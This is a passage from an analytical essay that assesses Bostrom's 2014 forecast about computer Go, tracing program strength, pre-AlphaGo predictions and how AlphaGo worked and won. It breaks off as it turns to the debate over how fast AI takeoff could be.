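Rémi Coulom, the French computer scientist who named Monte Carlo tree search, wrote Crazy Stone. The table lists only wins, so it makes the programs look stronger than they were. MoGo lost twice to Kim with seven stones a month after beating him with nine. Zen lost to both Ishida and Yoda at the same events where Crazy Stone played them, with the same four stones. Some of the professionals were also past their best. Takemiya had won world titles in the late 1980s and was 61 in 2012, and Ishida was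 64 in 2013.

The KGS ranks rose at about the same time. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (Ball 2012), a blog post by a programmer who was about 1 dan, lists the account Zen19 at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in early 2012, a rise of four ranks in three years. The page about the 1997 bet has Zen at 3 dan already in 2009, which would make the rise slower. Grace averaged Zen19's rating month by month and found a rise of close to one dan a year. Grace also found a rise of about one stone a year using a Sensei's Library list of the dates when various programs had held a rank for at least 20 rated games in a row. Bostrom's "about 1 dan/year" is therefore a fair reading of the KGS data.

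Zen reached 6 dan in March 2012, but in fast games, which overstate a program's strength. In *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), a Go forum discussion, one participant pointed out that Zen's fast account, which allowed 15 seconds a move, had reached 5 dan in June 2011, while its slow account, with 20 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, did so in January 2012. At one dan a year, that lag of six or seven months is worth a little over half a rank. So Zen was probably about 5½ dan in slow games when it reached 6 dan in fast ones, which is also what Wedd's rules give for the win over Takemiya. The two estimates agree more closely than such rough sources justify, but the agreement suggests that the starting point of Bostrom's forecast was about right.

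Then progress stalled. Programs needed four stones to beat a 9-dan professional in 2012, and still did in 2013 and 2014. In March 2015 Cho Chikun, 9 dan, gave Crazy Stone three stones and won. Before AlphaGo, no program on the list beat a 9-dan professional with fewer than four. Programs also stalled against amateurs. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen by the same score in 2015. Zen's best KGS rank was still 6 dan when DeepMind tested it for its 2016 paper.

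In July 2014, the month Bostrom's book came out, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) wrote in *Go-bot, go* that programs had improved dramatically after Monte Carlo methods arrived around 2005, but that progress had been slower "over the past few years". They still expected programs to match the best professionals "eventually", but gave no date. They also rated programs as equal to the best professionals on the small 9×9 board. The match list doesn't support this rating very well, since three professionals won all six of their 9×9 games against Zen in November 2012, and two others won all four of theirs in February 2014.

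The only long series of ratings from games between programs comes from CGOS, a server where programs play each other. It has a gap from 2012 to 2015, when the server was down. Yamashita (2020), in *CGOS max rating graph*, plotted the highest rating on the server and described slow progress from 2006 to 2012 and a big jump in 2016.

The implied strengths in the table rise by 1.5 stones a year from August 2008 to March 2012, then don't rise at all through March 2014. The average over the whole period is 0.95 stones a year, almost exactly Bostrom's figure, but by the time the book appeared, no program had improved at that rate for two years.

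### Hardware and software

How long a trend will last depends on what is driving it. Grace used two experiments to find out how much Go programs gained from computing power alone. In one, Baudiš and Gailly, who wrote the program Pachi, increased the number of simulated games it ran per move and measured its Elo rating against another program. In the other, from 2008, MoGo and a much weaker program, FatMan, played at a series of levels, each with twice the computation of the one below. The experimenters started MoGo at 64 simulated games per move and FatMan at 1,024, so that the two would begin at about the same strength.

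In both experiments, each doubling of computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. A program so had about a 65 percent chance of beating a copy of itself with half the computing power. Pachi gained less from extra computing power when it was spread across separate machines without fast shared memory. Grace estimated from these figures that hardware accounted for around half of progress in Go and better software for the rest. The estimate for chess was about the same.

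Zen's history allows a rough test of this. In August 2009 it played a public match on a computer with eight cores running at 2.26 GHz. By November 2012 it was using 30 cores at 4 GHz, on the same machines that ran its KGS accounts. This gave it between six and seven times the processing power. Grace estimates that a sixfold speedup adds around 260 Elo points in the middle of the range. Silver and colleagues' figures suggest 148 to 230 points per rank, so the extra hardware added between one and two ranks. Zen gained between three and five ranks over those years, depending on which source is right about 2009. Hardware would then explain between a quarter and 60 percent of the gain, so "around half" is reasonable.

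Other comparisons suggest that better software drove much of the progress. In 2008, MoGo needed 3,200 cores of a supercomputer to beat Kim with a nine-stone handicap. In 2012, Zen beat Takemiya with a four-stone handicap using 22 cores in four ordinary PCs. Zen's cores were faster, and MoGo probably wasted much of its supercomputer's power, but Zen must still have been a far better program.

Grace also noted that individuals or pairs had written Zen, Crazy Stone, Pachi, Aya and several other programs, and that university groups had written MoGo and Fuego. No large company was seriously involved. The one-stone-a-year trend reflects what very small teams achieved on computers they could borrow or afford, and nobody had data on what a larger effort could do.

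### Where "about a decade" could come from

At one dan a year, Zen would have gone from 6 dan in March 2012 to the level of an ordinary 9-dan professional by early 2015, less than a year after the book's publication.

Taken literally, the forecast implies that the world champion was ten ranks stronger than Zen, since a program gaining one dan a year would need ten years to catch up. A champion that strong could give Zen a handicap of ten or eleven stones. But Zen had just beaten Takemiya with a four-stone handicap, so the champion would have to be more than six stones stronger than Takemiya. Fewer than three stones separate the bottom of the professional scale from the top. The rate and the date in Bostrom's row are therefore inconsistent unless some other factor explains the difference.

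The next table shows what each of several extra assumptions does to the date. All the rows start from 6 dan in March 2012.

| Assumption | Stones to gain | Rate per year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target is an ordinary 9-dan professional | 3 | 1 | early 2015 |
| Fast games flatter the program by half a rank | 3½ | 1 | late 2015 |
| The champion is two stones above an ordinary 9 dan | 5 | 1 | early 2017 |
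| A KGS 9 dan is only as strong as a professional 1 dan | 5⅔ | 1 | late 2017 |
| Progress slows to half a dan a year | 3 | ½ | early 2018 |
| Fast games, a stronger champion and slower progress together | 5½ | ½ | early 2023 |
| Software stops improving and hardware doubles every two years | 3 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 2021 to 2026 |

Two stones is a generous allowance for the champion because the professional scale is narrow. The fourth row comes from *is KGS 9d a rough ruler for 1p strength?*, a forum discussion where one player guessed that a KGS 9 dan might equal a low-ranked Japanese professional. Wedd puts professional 1 dan more than two ranks lower. The handicap games support Wedd, because if the guess were right, Zen should have needed about six stones against Takemiya. Takemiya's age affects this comparison a little, but probably by less than two stones.

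In this row, Bostrom presents "about a decade" as what follows if the recent rate of progress continues, but none of the assumptions about ranks alone gives a date later than 2017. Reaching a decade requires progress to slow down. The most natural reading of the forecast is that Bostrom expected this, which would have been quite sensible in 2014, when programs had been stuck at four stones for two years.

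The last row of the table leads to the same answer by another route. Three stones are worth 440 to 690 Elo points. At 100 points per doubling, a program needs between four and a half and seven doublings of computing power to gain them, or 20 to 120 times as much. If processors double in power every two years, this takes nine to fourteen years without new ideas, and diminishing returns would make it longer. However, a rich sponsor doesn't have to wait for faster processors. Ball made this point in February 2012, writing that the existing version of Zen might become world champion with "a few more orders of magnitude" of computing time. This is doubtful, because Zen judged positions by simulating games that often went wrong, and simulating more of them would not have fixed every error. Still, a date forecast from hardware trends depends on assumptions about budgets as well as processors.

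Bostrom hedged the forecast by writing that programs "might" win "if" the rate of improvement continued. The hedge holds in a narrow sense, since programs stopped improving for about three years and then improved very suddenly. But it covers only a change in the rate, and at one dan a year the champion would have lost long before 2022.

Elsewhere in the same chapter, Bostrom is much more cautious about forecasting. He writes that AI researchers "have not had a strong record" of predicting how fast their field would move. Skeptics who said that machines would never do some task have repeatedly been wrong, while practitioners have more typically underestimated how hard it is to make a system work reliably in the real world. He also complains that experts surveyed about when machines would reach human level put too little probability on late dates. These are reasons to forecast with wide ranges,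 but the Go row gives a single date with no range. That date was also too late, whereas Bostrom's complaint about the surveys was that their answers leaned too early.

### Other forecasts made before AlphaGo

The usual date for the event these forecasts predicted is March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and a later version won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him. The table uses March 2016, and 2017 would change the errors by about a year.

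| Forecaster | Made in | Basis | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | 1997 | Weakness of the programs of the day | A hundred years or more | At least 81 years too late |
| Foresight Exchange bettors | 1997 | Betting odds | About 60% before 2020 | Happened in time |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 2007 | Deep Blue's method on faster hardware | Within ten years | Right date, wrong method |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | Extrapolated trend | About 2015 | One year too early |
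| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | Personal judgment | Maybe ten years | About eight years too late |
| Nick Bostrom | 2014 | KGS ranks | About a decade | Six to eight years too late |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | Personal judgment | Five years at most | Happened in time |

Soon after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a keen Go player, told a *New York Times* reporter that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. The reporter recalled the conversation in an article reprinted by the Deccan Herald. Hut argued that a reasonably intelligent person could learn enough in a few months to beat any existing program. That was probably true at the time, but Hut seems to have treated the programs' weakness as evidence of how fast they would improve, which it doesn't show.

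Players of an online betting game, the Foresight Exchange, did much better that same summer. Finney (1997), in *Computers and games*, a post to an email list, reported that they put the chance of a computer being Go champion before 2020 at about 60 percent. Finney took this to mean that a computer champion was unlikely soon. The figure suggests an even chance by some point in the late 2010s, which was an excellent forecast for 1997, although one correct forecast is only weak evidence that the bettors knew what they were doing.

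Another bet from 1997 concerned a lower level of play. Darren Cook, a software developer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan. John Tromp, a Dutch amateur of about that strength, thought the answers too optimistic and bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Tromp won the bet in December 2010 by winning all four games played against Many Faces of Go. Zen had a KGS rank of at least 3 dan by then and would have been a harder opponent, but its author had decided not to enter it. In a rematch in January 2012, Zen won by three games to one. Tromp had been right about the date by perhaps a year, partly because the strongest program did not play in 2010.

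David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, had the best forecasting record of anyone who made a prediction for Go. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he recalls betting £500 in 1968, more than half a year's salary, that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years. He won the bet, and later correctly predicted that a program would first beat the reigning chess champion in 1997. He had long expected a program to beat the reigning Go champion in about 2035. Chess programs had been improving steadily for decades when he made the 1997 prediction, and Go programs had no comparable record.

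Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, argued in a 2007 *IEEE Spectrum* article that a world-champion Go machine was possible within ten years. Hsu thought it would work as Deep Blue did, by brute-force search on very fast hardware. The date was right, and AlphaGo did use a lot of hardware, but it relied on neural networks to choose moves and judge positions, so most of Hsu's reasoning doesn't explain why the date was right.

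Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the progress of programs up to 2011 and expected them to pass the best people in four years. Of all the forecasts here with a definite date, this came closest. But the method's result depends heavily on when someone uses it, as the handicap wins in the earlier table show. A straight line from MoGo's win in August 2008 to Zen's in August 2011 rises 1.1 stones a year and reaches professional 9 dan in the middle of 2016. Ending the line at the Takemiya game in March 2012 instead gives the summer of 2014, and ending it in March 2014 gives the end of 2017. All three dates are closer to the truth than "a decade", but the forecast from 2014 had the most data and was less accurate than the one from 2011. The stall after 2012 was real, but taking it into account made the extrapolation worse because nobody could see in the data that neural networks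 were about to end it.

Most of the people who made informal guesses settled on ten years. When programs reached 5 dan on KGS in 2011, a participant in *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, another forum discussion, put better-than-human play "maybe 10 years" away. Coulom gave *Wired* the same figure in 2014, after Crazy Stone beat Yoda, though he said he didn't like making predictions. Bostrom's forecast of a decade dates from the same year. It is unclear whether any of them copied the number from another, but a round figure that stays at ten years while programs gain a rank and then stall doesn't look calculated. In his first chapter, Bostrom jokes that forecasts of human-level AI tend to put it two decades away because that is close enough to matter and far enough away to be safe for the forecaster.

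Coulom's error is more informative than Hut's because Coulom knew more about the strongest programs than almost anyone. By 2014 he had seen Crazy Stone need four handicap stones two years in a row. Bowling, the University of Alberta professor whose group built the poker program Cepheus, had no Go program of his own whose results could discourage him. When asked at a conference in early 2015, he gave a forecast of five years at most. This was only a remark in conversation, and an upper limit is easier to get right than a date. Around the same time, specialists at a game AI gathering generally agreed that Go programs would improve faster if Google or a similar company made a concerted effort.

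## From move-predicting networks to the defeat of Lee Sedol, 2014 to 2016

In December 2014, five months after Bostrom's book came out, two groups working independently published papers on training neural networks to predict the next move in a game of Go. One group, Clark and Storkey, worked at the University of Edinburgh. Of the four people in the other group, three worked at Google, two of them at DeepMind, and all four later helped write the paper that introduced AlphaGo.

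### Networks that imitate strong players

Both groups used convolutional networks, which had recently made computers much better at recognizing images. The network receives the board as a stack of 19×19 grids, each marking one fact about every point, such as whether the player to move has a stone there. Each layer combines information from a small square of points, usually 3×3, and passes the result to the next layer. Information travels one point further with every layer, so after twelve layers the output for a point can depend on stones about a dozen points away. The last layer gives each point a probability of being the next move.

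Training compares these probabilities with the moves strong players made in their games, and after each comparison adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the player's move more likely. The usual measure of success is accuracy, the share of positions from other games in which the network gives the highest probability to the move the player chose.

*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) describes an eight-layer network that predicted moves with 41.1 percent accuracy on professional games and 44.4 percent on KGS games, up from earlier records of 36.9 and 40.9 percent. Training took about four days on a single GPU. Clark and Storkey deliberately did not show the network the previous moves, because a network can score well by learning to play near the last stone, which teaches it little about Go. Without that information, the accuracy of an earlier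 network by other researchers had dropped from 34.6 to 21.8 percent.

They then let the network play, choosing the move it rated highest every time without looking ahead. It won 85 to 91 percent of its games against GNU Go, a program from before Monte Carlo tree search, and 12 to 14 percent against Fuego, which used it. They estimated the network's rank at 4 to 5 kyu, a rough figure because it depends on the ranks they assumed for the two opponents.

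Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a twelve-layer network on positions from 160,000 KGS games, and it predicted the move played 55.2 percent of the time. Aja Huang, a co-author and amateur 6 dan, guessed the move in 52 percent of a sample of the same positions. Many positions have several reasonable moves, so even a perfect player would fail to guess the move played in a good share of them.

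Small gains in accuracy made a large difference to playing strength. The smallest network that Maddison and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 37.5 percent and won 3 percent of its games against GNU Go, while the twelve-layer network won 97 percent. The large network also won almost half of its games against Pachi when Pachi ran 10,000 playouts per move, but only 11 percent at 100,000. Because the KGS games came from players of many ranks, the researchers included each player's rank in the network's input. With the rank set to 9 dan, the network beat a fixed opponent 68 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent at 1 dan.

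Clark and Storkey called combining a move-predicting network with tree search the most obvious next step, and thought the result could surpass the existing programs. Maddison and colleagues had already tried it. Their search ran about 47,000 playouts per second, but the network could evaluate only about 850 positions per second, so they let the search continue while the GPU worked and added the network's suggestions to the tree when they arrived. With 100,000 playouts per move, this program beat the network alone in 87 percent of games.

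So by the end of 2014 the main ingredients of a much stronger program were public. Bostrom could not have known about them when he wrote the book, but Bowling and other forecasters in 2015 could have.

### Darkforest and Zen19X

Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu put Facebook's program, darkforest, on KGS at the end of August 2015 and posted the first version of their paper, *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, on November 19. Its main new idea was to train a network to predict the next three moves instead of one. Accuracy on the next move rose by only about two percentage points, to 57.1 percent. But their best network, playing without search, beat Pachi at 100,000 playouts in 73 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the network of Maddison and colleagues. Predicting three moves explains only part of the improvement, because this network was also trained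 on professional games and its training was tuned further.

Their three successive versions, none of which searched ahead, reached 1 kyu to 1 dan, 2 dan and 3 dan on KGS. The last was six or seven ranks stronger than the 4 to 5 kyu that Clark and Storkey had estimated a year earlier. It judged the whole board well but sometimes lost a group of stones in a simple local fight. It could also misread a ladder, a long chase across the board in which one side keeps threatening to capture, so Tian and Zhu added a small separate search for ladders.

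They then added Monte Carlo tree search, limited to the network's top three to five moves in each position. With 75,000 playouts per move on 44 GPUs, this version held a steady KGS rank of 5 dan, about level with the leading programs. It also won one game and lost one against a Korean 6 dan professional, with a four-stone handicap. By Wedd's rules, that result implies a strength of about 4½ dan, which is consistent with the KGS rank.

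Other programmers were also using neural networks. Wedd also organized regular tournaments for programs on KGS, and a program with an eight-layer network had entered the *Hundred and eleventh KGS Computer Go Tournament*. Yamashita (2015), in *2015 CGF Open*, reports that a new program called nlp tied for third place on the 9×9 board at a Japanese tournament in October 2015 by always playing its network's first choice. In the *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016), held on January 10, Zen finished first, the Korean program DolBaram second and darkforest third. Yamashita's Aya entered with a twelve-layer network. Tian and Zhu blamed a bug in darkforest's time management for its loss to Zen from a winning position, and believed it would otherwise have finished first.

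The strongest of these programs was Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen that had lost only one game in the *Hundred and fifteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2015). In January 2016 it briefly held a rank of 7 dan on KGS, reportedly because its author had added neural networks. This ended a stall of almost four years. When Zen first reached 6 dan in 2012, participants in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* voted on how long a program would take to hold a steady 7 dan. Of 27 voters, 24 said less than three years and two said more than five. Nobody chose three to five years, which turned out to be correct.

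Handicap games did not yet clearly reflect Zen19X's new rank. On February 7, 2016, Zen, running on the same hardware, beat Atsushi Ida, a Japanese professional 8 dan, with four handicap stones. Under Wedd's rules, this win corresponds to about 5 dan. A strong amateur who reviewed the game thought four stones had been too many, so the result may be weak evidence of how much Zen had improved.

All of this except the game against Ida was public before DeepMind announced AlphaGo on January 27, 2016. But AlphaGo had already beaten a professional in October 2015, and DeepMind submitted its paper to *Nature* on November 11, eight days before Tian and Zhu posted theirs. Someone who followed only the programs on KGS would have seen neural networks restart the trend, but would have rated the best program two or three ranks too low.

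### Training AlphaGo

AlphaGo used four separate predictors, and Silver and colleagues trained them in order, each building on the ones before.

AlphaGo's simplest move predictor was a fast playout policy, which chose moves from small patterns of stones. It predicted the human move only 24.2 percent of the time, but it chose a move in 2 millionths of a second, about 1,500 times faster than a neural network. AlphaGo used it to play simulated games to the end.

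The policy network that followed was a 13-layer convolutional network trained on about 28 million positions from KGS games between players of 6 to 9 dan. It was trained the same way as in the 2014 papers, over three weeks on 50 GPUs. The version AlphaGo used in matches had an accuracy of 55.4 percent. The best accuracy, 57.0 percent, came from a larger network whose output was averaged over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took more than ten times as long to run. Without search, this slower version won 69 percent of its games against the match version. Inside AlphaGo's search it won only 5 percent, because the program had time to examine far fewer positions.

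In the third stage, the policy network improved by playing against itself. Each opponent was an earlier version of the network, chosen at random from a pool, so that it would not learn to beat only its latest self. After every game, the program went back over the moves and adjusted the weights by

Δρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

Here ρ stands for the weights, p(a|s) is the probability the network assigned to move a in position s, and z is 1 if the player who made the move won and −1 if they lost. The rule makes every move by the winner a little more likely and every move by the loser a little less likely. The rule is crude because winners also make bad moves, but over many games good moves appear more often on the winning side. The training used 1.28 million games and took one day.

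The improved network won more than 80 percent of its games against the network it had started from. Without search, it won 85 percent of its games against Pachi at 100,000 playouts per move. The following table compares its result against Pachi with those of the earlier networks, which also played without search.

| Network | Made public | Games won against Pachi |
|---|---|---|
| Maddison and colleagues | December 2014 | 11% |
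| Darkforest, first version | August 2015 | 27% |
| Darkforest, second version | November 2015 | 59% |
| Darkforest, third version | Late 2015 | 73% |
| AlphaGo's policy network after self-play | January 2016 | 85% |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because Tian and Zhu used a newer version of Pachi and let it keep calculating during its opponent's turn. Still, networks without search appear to have gained about 660 Elo points in little more than a year, or nearly three amateur ranks by Silver and colleagues' conversion. Most of that gain came from outside DeepMind.

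The last part was the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Earlier Go programs had lacked this kind of evaluation function.

Silver and colleagues first trained the value network on complete KGS games, but its mean squared error was 0.37 on new games, compared with 0.19 on the training games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same final result, so each game supplied about 200 nearly identical examples. The network could therefore memorize who won each game without learning what a winning position looks like.

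AlphaGo's developers solved the memorization problem by creating over 30 million new games and taking only one position from each. In each game, the program picked a random point and let the original policy network, which imitates people, play up to it. It then made one completely random legal move, and the stronger self-play network played both sides to the end. The position after the random move and the game's result went into the training data. The random move produced positions that the network would otherwise seldom have encountered in training. After a week of training on 50 GPUs, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network had stopped memorizing.

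One evaluation by the value network came close to the accuracy of playing out the position many times with the strong self-play network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

The three training runs add up to 29 days on 50 GPUs, or about four years on a single GPU, not counting the 30 million games. Tian and Zhu had trained each of their networks in about two weeks on four GPUs. Petr Baudiš, the main author of Pachi, made this point in a computer-go mailing list discussion of the paper by Silver and colleagues. Baudiš thought the huge amount of computation was a big part of why the approach had worked, but added that it is hard to make extra hardware useful, as anyone who had run tree search on many machines would know.

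### How the search combines them

AlphaGo's search has the same four steps as ordinary MCTS, with two changes. The program chooses which branch to follow using the policy network's opinion as well as past results, and it judges new positions with the value network as well as a playout. At each point in the tree it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations through the move, from −1 to 1. P is the probability the policy network gives the move, n is the number of simulations through it, N is the total for all moves in the position, and c is a constant, which Silver and colleagues set to 5. The UCB formula gave the same exploration bonus to any two moves that had been visited equally often. Here the bonus is also proportional to P, so the program tries the moves a strong player might choose long before it tries the others.

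Take a position with three possible moves after 100 simulations.

| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 74 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 24 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | −0.30 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

The policy network strongly prefers A, but B has done better so far, so the next simulation goes through B. When it reaches a position that the program has not yet evaluated, the value network estimates the position's value and the fast policy plays the game to the end. Suppose the estimate is 0.30 and the game ends in a loss, which counts as −1. AlphaGo averages the two to get −0.35 and adds this to the record of every move on the path. B's average falls from 0.25 to 0.23 and its bonus shrinks slightly, leaving its total at 0.61, just ahead of A's. A second result like this would lower B's total to 0.58, and the following simulation would go through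 A.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, which here is A. But since B has the higher average, the match version would search longer first. It resigned when its best move had a value below −0.8, where −0.8 is equivalent to a 10 percent chance of winning.

This search used the original policy network, which imitates people, rather than the stronger version from self-play. The original worked better here, presumably because people consider a range of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on a single move. The self-play version was better for training the value network.

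To make the search fast, AlphaGo ran the tree and the playouts on CPUs and the networks on GPUs. The single-machine match version used 40 search threads. Each thread temporarily recorded three losses for the moves it passed on its way down the tree, so that the others would not all follow the same promising line, and removed those losses when its own result came back. During its match in October 2015, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

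### What each part contributed

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo's parts by removing them. Each version had five seconds per move and ran on the same machine, with 48 processors and 8 GPUs.

| Version | Elo rating | Loss from removal |
|---|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo | 2,890 | |
| No value network | 2,416 | 474 |
| No playouts | 2,177 | 713 |
| No policy network | 2,077 | 813 |
| Value network only | 1,655 | 1,235 |
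| Policy network only, no search | 1,517 | 1,373 |
| Playouts only | 1,457 | 1,433 |

Versions without the policy network used a quick pattern-based predictor instead. In the same tournament, Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 and Zen 1,888. Darren Cook, who had collected the forecasts for the 1997 bet, noted on the mailing list that any two of AlphaGo's three main parts were enough to beat both programs.

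Many programmers admired the value network most, yet removing it weakened AlphaGo the least, by 474 points, or about two amateur ranks. This is probably because playouts also judge positions, in a different way. Removing the network also freed six of the eight GPUs for the policy network, which made up for part of the loss. The difference might therefore have been larger or smaller on other hardware.

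Without its value network, AlphaGo had the same basic design as the programs of Maddison and colleagues and of Tian and Zhu, in which a policy network guided a search that relied on playouts. This version was rated 2,416, nearly 500 points above Crazy Stone. Much of AlphaGo's lead over older programs therefore came from an idea that had been public for a year, carried out with more computation and skill.

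The complete AlphaGo program, running on one machine, won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it four stones. Silver and colleagues kept the usual komi in these games, which made the handicap worth three extra moves. Crazy Stone was 6 dan on KGS, so winning 77 percent of games with an effective handicap of three stones put AlphaGo at about 10 on Wedd's scale, a stone above a 9-dan professional.

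Games against a person gave a lower estimate of AlphaGo's strength. Fan Hui, the European champion, was a professional 2 dan, which converts to 6⅔. A stronger version of AlphaGo, running on many machines, won eight of ten games against him, which suggests a lead of about one rank and a strength of less than 8. Ten games leave a wide margin of error, but the difference between the estimates is probably real. Baudiš pointed out that tree-search programs share certain weaknesses, so a program that plays only against others of its kind rarely loses because of them.

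### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

Fan Hui played AlphaGo in London from October 5 to 9, 2015, with one formal and one informal game each day. The formal games allowed an hour per player and then 30 seconds a move, while the informal ones allowed 30 seconds a move from the start. Fan chose these conditions, and the two sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count. AlphaGo won all five formal games, the first by 2½ points and the rest by resignation. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full board without a handicap.

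Fan won the informal games on the first and last days, so AlphaGo won that series three to two. Its two losses may have been chance, since with a 79 percent chance of winning each game, AlphaGo would lose at least two games out of five more than a quarter of the time. They were still surprising, because fast games usually favor the machine. Hideki Kato, a developer of Zen, suspected that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds a move in both the formal and informal games, in which case only Fan had less time to think in the informal ones.

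Fan was also far from the top. In the summer of 2016 Go Ratings ranked him 539th in the world. In the forum discussion *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, Uberdude thought even that was too high because most of Fan's wins were against Europeans. The result therefore left much doubt about AlphaGo's next match, against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles.

Many Go programmers expected Lee to win. Baudiš wrote that he would bet on Lee if people explained computers' weaknesses to Lee, since AlphaGo did not seem to have fixed tree search's trouble with reading long fights. He thought it would collapse if Lee steered the game into a complicated race between groups trying to capture each other. According to a comment that Cook passed on, Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, gave AlphaGo less than a 5 percent chance. These judgments were reasonable, but they were based on games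 from October, and DeepMind had five more months to improve the program.

The match took place in Seoul from March 9 to 15, 2016, for a prize of a million dollars. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) recorded it game by game. Each player had two hours and then three periods of 60 seconds. AlphaGo won the match by winning the first three games. Its move 37 in the second game surprised the professional commentators. DeepMind put the chance that a person would play there at 1 in 10,000. The policy network imitates people, so it must have given the move a very low probability, and the search must have rated the move highly enough to outweigh that.

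Lee won the fourth game. AlphaGo answered his move 78 with a mistake and resigned after move 180. DeepMind gave move 78 the same 1 in 10,000 chance, which probably explains the poor answer, since the search spends few simulations on replies that the policy network rates as very unlikely. Baudiš had been right that such a weakness existed, but Lee found it in only one game of five. AlphaGo won the last game after 280 moves, the longest of the match according to the log, and took the match four games to one.

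DeepMind's Hassabis wrote on the Google blog that AlphaGo had won four games "to everyone's surprise, including ours". IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Final Game In Match Against Champion Go Player* noted that people had expected Go to remain beyond computers for many years. In *Computer Go Using Deep Learning*, a survey in Japanese, Ito and Muramatsu (2016) described the move-prediction papers of 2014 and 2015 as an omen. They thought AlphaGo had gone beyond what researchers expected from those papers, above all by learning to evaluate positions, which strong players do partly by feel.

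One five-game match is not overwhelming evidence that AlphaGo was the better player. If two players are equal, a particular one has a 19 percent chance of winning 4–1 or 5–0. The later results removed the doubt.

### From Lee Sedol to Ke Jie

David Fotland, who wrote Many Faces of Go, predicted in January 2016 that several strong programs using similar techniques would exist within a year. The other programs improved quickly, but from a much lower level. By that summer Zen had beaten a professional 9 dan with three stones and a professional 6 dan with two, though it had also lost several games with two stones. Both wins convert to 6½ dan on Wedd's scale. According to *The second Go Denou-sen match, Cho Chihun vs DeepZenGo* (2016), an announcement by the Nihon Ki-in, the Japanese Go association, a new version of Zen based on deep learning reached 9 dan on KGS in September. In November it won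 one of three games against Cho Chikun without a handicap.

AlphaGo meanwhile won more than 50 games in a row against top professionals, playing online under an assumed name. DeepMind admitted this in the first days of January 2017, as Tayek (2017) told the mailing list in *it's alphago*. The games were fast, which favors a program, but so many wins without a loss are hard to explain unless AlphaGo was much stronger than its opponents.

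In May 2017, AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China. It won the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but this does not mean the game was close. AlphaGo maximizes its chance of winning, not its score, so it gives away points when it is safely ahead.

### The size of the forecast's error

The size of the forecast's error depends on when Bostrom's decade began and on who counts as "the human world champion". Several international tournaments award world titles in Go, which has no single world championship. The message that quoted Ke's opinion of AlphaGo labeled both Ke and Mi Yuting "world champ". Lee had the best record of the previous decade, but Ke had beaten him in the final of an international tournament in January 2016, two months before the AlphaGo match. The forecast came true in March 2016 if a world champion is a player with many world titles, or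 in May 2017 if it is the best player at the time.

The table shows how many years too late the forecast was for each of these dates and each possible start of the decade.

| Decade counted from | Forecast date | Error, if Lee was champion | Error, if Ke was champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen's 6-dan rank, March 2012 | March 2022 | 6.0 years | 4.8 years |
| Publication, July 2014 | July 2024 | 8.3 years | 7.2 years |

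The forecast's "about a decade" is more naturally counted from the book's publication in 2014, when readers first saw it, than from 2012. AlphaGo beat Lee 20 months after publication and Ke 34 months after, instead of about 120. Counting from 2012, the date of Bostrom's last data point, makes the error smaller, but the wins still came after only four or five years.

The date of the Ke match also makes the forecast look slightly more accurate than it was. The date depended on when sponsors and players could arrange the match, and AlphaGo's online wins suggest that it could have beaten Ke by the start of January 2017. Using that date increases the errors in the last column to 5.2 and 7.5 years.

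Even someone who stretched "about" to mean seven years and started counting in 2012 would have expected a program to beat the champion in March 2019, almost two years after Ke lost.

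## The dispute over whether AlphaGo broke the trend

Bostrom's forecast was five to eight years too late, but that doesn't show that AlphaGo was ahead of the trend. At one dan a year, the KGS trend reached the level of a professional 9 dan in 2015 and that of a somewhat stronger champion in 2017, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol between those dates. Many people who follow AI still saw a sudden jump, and a few of them have argued about its size for years.

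The dispute over Go is part of a larger disagreement about "takeoff", the passage from AI that roughly matches people to AI that far surpasses them. Takeoff might last months or less, leaving little time to react, or it might take years of visible improvement. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the gradual view from the economist Robin Hanson, who debated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who revived it in 2018.

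### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

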